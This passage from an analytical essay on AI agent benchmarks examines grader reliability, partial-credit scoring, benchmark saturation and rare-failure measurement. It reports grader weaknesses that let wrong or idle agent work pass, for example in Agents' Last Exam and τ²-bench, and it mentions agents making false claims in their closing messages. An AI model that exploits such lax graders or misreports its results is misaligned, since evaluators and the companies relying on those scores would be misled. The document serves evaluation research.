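MCP-Atlas has a different kind of defect, which lies in the single AI judge that grades all 500 tasks. When the judge graded the same answer to each task twice, with the randomness in its word choice turned off, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. One of the two verdicts must be wrong each time, so at least 72 of the 1,000 verdicts, or 7.2 per cent, were wrong. Scores from this judge therefore cannot separate an agent at 95 per cent from one at 99. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5 per cent off, but it rejected values 4 per cent off on 100 tasks and accepted values 6 per cent off on 40.

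Of the 158 surviving suspicions about the official graders in Agents' Last Exam, 91 are that a grader accepts wrong work and 29 that it is too strict. One grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another, for a medical survival analysis, searches the agent's script for certain patterns but doesn't run it, and it passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

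On 23 τ²-bench airline tasks, an agent that does nothing gets full marks, so the fixes to the airline set have not removed the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in the original τ-bench. On another 33 τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejects an idle agent but catches only about half of the near misses.

Filtering tasks by difficulty doesn't remove those with lenient graders, because agents that can't do most of a task never get far enough for a weak final check to pass their incorrect work.

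Zhang and colleagues' tool also makes AI-written graders look less promising as a remedy, because they tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the graders from *Veritas* accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions, so a benchmark that relied on them would have a very low ceiling.

### What happens to real passes

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested constructed examples. Sediqin and colleagues, at the data company Centific, examined the recorded passes of real agents. They ran five agents on 108 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which produced 84 passes, and put each pass through four checks:

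- The benchmark's own grader gives the same result when someone reruns it on the saved work.
- The answer comes from a computation or a source that appears in the record of the run.
- The agent's closing message contains no serious false claim.
- The agent's result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs of the task.

Only 19 of the 84 passes (23 per cent) met all four conditions. On 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, 76 of 180 passes met them, and unstable results were the main reason for rejection.

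The checks test whether a pass is good evidence that the agent can do the job again, which a company would want to know before leaving it unsupervised. The 77 per cent of passes on Agents' Last Exam that failed the checks were therefore not necessarily wrong. An honest, correct pass fails the fourth check if the agent passes the task only three times in five, and it fails the first if nobody can rerun the grader outside its original environment. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam changed band between runs.

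### Full and partial credit

The choice of scoring rule can change a score more than any of these defects. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks within 500 steps but earned 54.8 per cent of the available credit. Completed tasks earn full credit, so it must have earned about 43 per cent of the credit on the rest. If a new model's partial-credit score of 55 per cent were compared with Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6 per cent, the new model would appear far ahead even though the two were about level on partial credit.

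Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that completes most of a two-hour task but misses a final check. Partial credit distinguishes the two, which is useful on a benchmark where most agents fail most tasks, and it is less sensitive to luck. But the score depends on how the benchmark's creators divided the task into checkpoints and weighted them.

Near the top of the scale, an agent's partial-credit score can be far higher than the share of tasks it completes. A typical OSWorld 2.0 task has 27 checkpoints. If an agent met each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would earn 95 per cent of the credit but complete only 25 per cent of the tasks. To complete 99 per cent, it would have to meet 99.96 per cent of the checkpoints. Real failures cluster, which narrows the gap but does not reverse it, so a partial score of 95 per cent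 is still a poor guide to how often an agent completes the whole task.

For unattended work, requiring full credit is usually the better measure. The shop's monthly report could have the right layout, dates and list of products but the wrong total, and still earn most of the partial credit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* compromises by counting a task as passed once the agent has earned 95 per cent of the credit, which works only if nothing essential is worth less than 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a set of 34 software tasks with a budget of 20 hours each, scores attempts from 0 to 100 per cent. On tasks of that size, such as rebuilding a large program in another language, evaluators would learn very little from a pass or fail.

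Scoring rules also differ in which attempts they count. The default accuracy figure in τ²-bench leaves out runs that fail to execute, including runs that crash because the agent sent a malformed command. *MAD-OPD* follows this rule and accepts an evaluation if at least 90 per cent of its runs executed normally. An agent that crashed in 5 per cent of its runs and succeeded in all the others would score 100 per cent, although a company using it would see 50 failures in every 1,000 jobs. DeepSWE's leaderboard leaves out errors by the model's provider, but it counts a run as a failure if it times out or if the agent exceeds the amount of text it can handle.

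### Whether to replace or keep old benchmarks

Replacing a benchmark with a harder one is most justified when the purpose is to compare capabilities. Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.8 and 78.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gap of 4.9 points. On version 3.0 the gap was 12.7 points. Desktop work is also further from being solved than scores on the original OSWorld might suggest. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on a verified version of that benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, but it completes only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 1.6 hours.

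Shi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark usually reproduce most of its full ranking of agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. On this view, running a large old benchmark that every agent passes wastes computing time.

Nadgir and colleagues argue against replacing benchmarks once they saturate, a habit they call "retire-and-replace". In their view, developers wrongly treat a whole benchmark as saturated when only its accuracy scores are. When the best agents tie on accuracy, the benchmark can still be used to compare their cost and consistency, and to measure how much their results depend on the harness. Abandoning a benchmark at saturation also means dropping it just when its faults are easiest to find, as CORE-Bench's were, and starting again with one whose faults are undiscovered. This happened with SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement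 and later stopped supporting.

Their own paper also contains a good argument for new tasks. Developers who work against a fixed benchmark adjust their prompts, tools and time limits in response to failures on it, so a high score may partly reflect that adaptation. The paper's second set of tasks, from other scientific fields, is a modest replacement.

Researchers can compare agents' costs on a hard benchmark as well as on an easy one. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were nearly tied, at 34.4 and 33.8 per cent, and Sol was about 40 per cent cheaper. Reliability is a stronger reason than cost to keep old benchmarks, because high success rates are hard to study on tasks that agents mostly fail.

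Terminal-Bench's team takes a position between the two by keeping one benchmark, repairing it in numbered releases and removing tasks that have become too easy. It counts a task as saturated when every model of the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. Two tasks met this condition for version 4.0.

That rule is reasonable for ranking models but makes rare failures harder to measure. If six models each fail a task 2 per cent of the time, there is a 55 per cent chance that all 30 attempts succeed and the team drops the task. It would be more useful to move such tasks to a separate set and keep running them, as some product teams already do with their own old tasks.

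### Whether a hard benchmark can measure rare failures

A hard benchmark contains too few tasks that the agent can do reliably. An agent that passes 34 per cent of Terminal-Bench 3.0's 74 tasks passes about 25. Even if it passed those 25 on every run, its failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as 11 per cent. The real figure could be even higher, because the evaluator chose the 25 tasks after seeing that the agent passed them.

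The total score doesn't reveal careless failures either, because they are far fewer than the tasks that the agent can't do at all. If an agent has the skill for 34 per cent of the tasks and fails 1 per cent of its attempts at them through carelessness, its expected score falls from 34.0 to 33.7 per cent, a smaller drop than the 1.4 points that one task is worth.

For tasks such as speeding up a program, Harbor-Index's grader also passes only results that beat the best known one. An agent that matched the record every time would be extremely reliable in practice but would fail every such task. The 82 tasks come from 29 benchmarks, and most benchmarks contribute only two or three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) could use only benchmarks with at least three tasks in its analysis.

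Hard benchmarks show which failures to look for. On OSWorld 2.0, agents handled individual clicks and commands well but dropped constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. An evaluator could build short tasks to test for each weakness, such as a refund request in which the customer corrects the amount halfway through.

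Measuring how often such failures happen takes many easy, clean tasks. Older task sets can be a good starting point. Rabanser and colleagues chose tau-bench partly because it gives the agent explicit rules and its grading is deterministic. But it has only 50 airline tasks, far fewer than the 3,000 or so needed to claim 99.9 per cent reliability.

Three thousand easy tasks may take less time to check than a hundred hard ones. Two people who each complete all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks need roughly 350 hours in total, based on the median time per task. If they each complete 3,000 two-minute tasks, they need 200 hours. Writing the tasks would take longer than that, and the checkers would also have to read the tests.

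Evaluators would have to choose the easy tasks by how long they take a person, not by whether agents pass them. Keeping only the tasks that agents pass would reverse the difficulty filter, discarding tasks that expose rare failures and keeping those with weak tests. The resulting benchmark would appear free of errors, and nearly every agent would score close to 100 per cent.

If the graders rejected 1 per cent of correct work, which is about what Datacurve claims for DeepSWE, a nearly perfect agent would have about 30 recorded failures in 3,000 tasks. A reviewer could read them all and separate the false ones from the real ones. Checking the passes would take much more work. To show that fewer than one pass in 1,000 is wrong, someone would have to read about 3,000 of them without finding an error, or trust the grader. A program can be trusted to that degree only where the correct result is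 exact, such as a refund of the right amount to the right account. A set of such tasks would provide little information about how often an agent fails at work that takes judgement to check.
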